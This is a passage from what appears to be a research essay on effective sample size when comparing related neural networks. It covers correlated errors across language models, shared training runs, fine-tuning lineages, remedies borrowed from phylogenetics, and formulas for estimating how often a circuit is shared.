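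Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but on the first leaderboard the difference was only about two percentage points after controlling for accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models do. On the second leaderboard the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for accuracy.

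Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-sample formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the panel is treated as one group of nine, the formula gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above $1/0.391$, about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than its best member at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

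Other experiments give similar or lower counts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had language models bet on the answers to questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities from 15 open models.

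| Source | Answers combined | Correlation of errors | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from models in seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10, from one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10, from different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that differences in company and architecture are weak proxies for independence between models. They base this partly on Kim and colleagues' results, so it isn't really a separate finding. To look for a better proxy, they measured how much one model's text helps a compression program shorten another model's text, and then whether the two models chose the same wrong answers on ten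 unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose text had less structure in common failed together less. Agreement on errors, corrected for chance, fell from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs were not independent.

Some separate evidence counts against relying on family names. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlation within families from the correlation between them.

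### Why these figures are not figures for mechanisms

None of these correlations can be used in the formula as the $r$ for a circuit. One reason is that they measure whether models tend to go wrong on the same questions, whereas the $r$ for a circuit measures whether networks that share a recipe tend to have it or lack it together. Models could have highly correlated errors and still have or lack a particular circuit independently of one another.

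As with the recipes, the number of independent cases depends on what the answers are used to estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to a question share and a part that varies from answer to answer. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance, so thirty answers count as only 1.1 independent observations of the true quantity. But for a given question, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated, so the same thirty answers are close to thirty independent observations of how the model tends to answer that question.

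Networks may also share errors for reasons that have little to do with shared mechanisms. For example, two networks trained on the same false statement may repeat it through quite different mechanisms. Fortuna and Bertalanič list similar training text, properties of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key as causes of shared errors. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will seem to share an error. They judged that 5.5% of their questions might have faulty answers, but removing these changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so the key was not the main source of shared errors in their data.

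The correlation between copies' errors can change while the network stays the same. Begin and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, in ten copies of one Llama model. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. The ten copies count as one case for a claim about circuits at any temperature, because they are the same network.

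Using error correlations in place of $r$ could overstate or understate how dependent the networks are. Networks that behave alike can have different circuits, in which case their errors would make them seem more dependent than they are. Two language models of very different ability may both have induction heads but make quite different mistakes, which would make them seem less dependent. $r$ also has to be measured separately for each property. For the Pythia seeds, it would probably differ between the time at which previous-token heads form and the layer in which they form.

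### Runs that share part of their training

Networks trained with different seeds from the same half-trained network are more closely related than networks that share only a recipe. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula for how much less these branches disagree than fully separate runs can be turned into an effective sample size. Each branch alone is an ordinary complete run, so the missing disagreement is variation that the branches share. Its fraction of the total variation can serve as $r$, with the shared checkpoint in place of the recipe.

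Ten branches that separate halfway through training have an $r$ of about 0.63, so they count as only 1.5 independent runs, though training them takes as much compute as 5.5. If they separate after a fortieth of the training, $r$ is about 0.17, and the ten branches still count as only four independent runs. These conversions are rough because the measure of disagreement behaves like a variance only when predictions are fairly close.

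Adapters are even less independent. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a fixed network. Adapters trained on a checkpoint about five-eighths of the way through training showed a quarter to a half as much disagreement as ordinary branches from the same point. At that level, ten adapters would count as about 1.1 independent runs.

Sharing the order of the training data reduces independence less than this. Networks that saw the data in the same order but had different starting weights disagreed almost as much as fully independent runs, with a difference of about 4%. A team that can't reshuffle its data can therefore still get nearly independent predictions by changing the starting weights.

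Larger networks disagree less across seeds. In the trend fitted to Pythia, disagreement drops by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in size. This doesn't show that $r$ rises with size, because disagreement between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size, which differ in more than their seeds, also falls by about a quarter. If the variation between recipes and the variation between seeds shrink together, their ratio doesn't change. All these measurements are of predictions, so for mechanisms they give at best a reason to expect that sharing even a little early training matters.

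### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced this problem in the late 1880s. Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and argued from the patterns that societies develop through similar stages. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of those societies might have inherited their customs from a common ancestor or copied them from neighbours. *Parasites and politics* reports that Galton called such cases "duplicate copies" of an original. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces the same concern through anthropology, biology and linguistics.

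Treating related cases as independent can change a study's results. *From Text to Thought* describes a much-cited correlation between how common infectious disease is in a culture and how politically conservative the culture is. Many scholars took it as evidence that disgust makes people conservative. Once researchers allowed for shared language families and regions, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

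Fine-tuning is the clearest example of one network descending from another, because each fine-tuned copy starts with all of its base network's mechanisms. If ten fine-tuned versions of one Llama model contain the same circuit, the most likely explanation is that they inherited it from the base model. The ten then count as roughly one independent case for a claim about how training produces circuits. They may count as more than one for a different claim, such as that the circuit survives fine-tuning.

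Such relations are very common. According to *PhyloLM* (2024), most newly released models are not made from scratch, and only a small minority come with clear details of their training. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model for images and text and the related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect. But a Google model and a Writer model did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

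Distillation, in which developers train a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs, is a less direct kind of descent than inheriting weights. The student may start from random weights and could learn to produce the teacher's behaviour with a different circuit. A teacher and its ten students might therefore count as nearly one case for a claim about errors but several for a claim about circuits. If the students also start from a common base model, they are related through both their weights and the behaviour they learned.

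### Remedies from the study of species and cultures

One remedy is to choose cases that are only distantly related. Anthropologists sorted roughly 1,200 peoples into about 200 groups of closely related cultures and picked 186 societies to represent them. The equivalent for networks would be to include only base models and leave out their fine-tuned versions. This throws away data, and it doesn't remove the dependence between base models trained on much the same web pages.

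Another approach is to keep all the cases and add an effect for each family to the statistical model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, fits a separate baseline and a separate effect of size for each model family. Without these terms, its confidence intervals would be too narrow. But *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that a baseline for each language family doesn't capture the structure within families, where some members are much closer than others. A baseline for each model family has the same problem when the family contains several sizes, versions and fine-tuned copies.

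Biologists deal with that structure by using the whole family tree. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, assumes that a trait drifts at random along each branch, so that two species are correlated in proportion to the history they share. For estimating the flower size of the ancestor of 25 plant species, the 25 count as 5.5 independent cases. For a tree of 49 mammals the figure is 6.1. Adding species can't push it past

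$$\frac{kT}{t}$$

where $k$ is the number of branches that leave the root, $t$ is the length of the shortest of them and $T$ is the distance from the root to the present. Recipes and seeds form a simple tree of this kind. Each recipe is a branch of length $t$ that splits into seeds, so $r$ is $t/T$, and Ané's ceiling is the $k/r$ found above.

Ané also found that a well-chosen sample of 15 species gave almost as large an effective sample as either full tree, so anyone who knows the tree can save a lot of work. The ceiling Ané found applies to averages, not to how two traits vary together. Many seeds of a few recipes would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how common a circuit is, but they could still show that networks with the circuit behave differently from networks without it, provided both kinds occur among the seeds.

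A tree of networks needs branch lengths, but training time is not a suitable measure of them. Under Ané's assumption, runs that share the first fortieth of their training would have a correlation of 0.025. In results from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the correlation between such runs' predictions was about 0.17, so early training contributes much more to the correlation than its duration would imply.

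If developers don't disclose a network's ancestry, researchers would also have to reconstruct it. *PhyloLM* does this from outputs, treating a prompt like a gene and the possible next tokens like variants of that gene, and it recovers known families quite well. This risks some circularity, because unrelated networks may give similar outputs. When the weights are available, they are better evidence of fine-tuning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later a branch left its parent run, the more closely its final weights correlated with the parent's. Distillation may leave no such trace in the weights, so outsiders may have only the outputs as evidence of it.

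### Measuring the correlation for a mechanism

To estimate $r$ for a circuit, someone would have to look for it in several seeds of several recipes. For a yes-or-no property the calculation is easy. Let $M_w$ be how often two networks from the same recipe match, in that both have the circuit or both lack it, and let $M_b$ be how often two networks from different recipes match. Then

$$r = \frac{M_w - M_b}{1 - M_b}$$

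If networks match 95% of the time within recipes and 50% of the time between them, $r$ is 0.9. The quantity $r$ is close to Davies's measure of how uniform a class is, except that it excludes the matches that would occur anyway.

The number of recipes matters more than the number of seeds. Suppose the property is a graded score that varies roughly normally, and the estimate is 0.9. With two recipes of nine seeds each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to almost 1. With 25 recipes of three seeds each, it runs from about 0.82 to 0.95.

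Comparing networks in pairs can make the data look more plentiful than they are. Tieman and Markou's 38 models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. If $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance due to individual models and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance peculiar to each pair, the average over all pairs of $M$ models has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled whole models to calculate their margins of error. A study of networks from a few recipes would have to resample whole recipes.

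Random variation in the search for the circuit also lowers $r$, because it makes seeds look more different than they are. This is another reason to repeat the search in each network. A search biased towards the expected circuit hides differences between recipes as well as between seeds.

If every network has the circuit, as a believer in universality would hope, $M_w$ and $M_b$ are both 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. We then can't tell whether 18 networks count as two cases or 18. Estimating $r$ requires recipes that produce networks that lack the circuit. Without such recipes, the cautious choice is to assume that $r$ is 1 and count each recipe as one case.

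A first attempt could use existing networks. Magnusson and colleagues completed three seeds on each of 25 datasets, which gives 75 networks of a billion parameters each. At $r = 0.9$ these would count as about 27 independent cases for a claim about training data, whereas the ten Pythia seeds of one size would count as 1.1. The figure of 27 may be too high if the datasets draw on the same web pages. All 75 networks come from one team's training setup, so they are still a single case for a claim about how architecture or training method affects the circuit.
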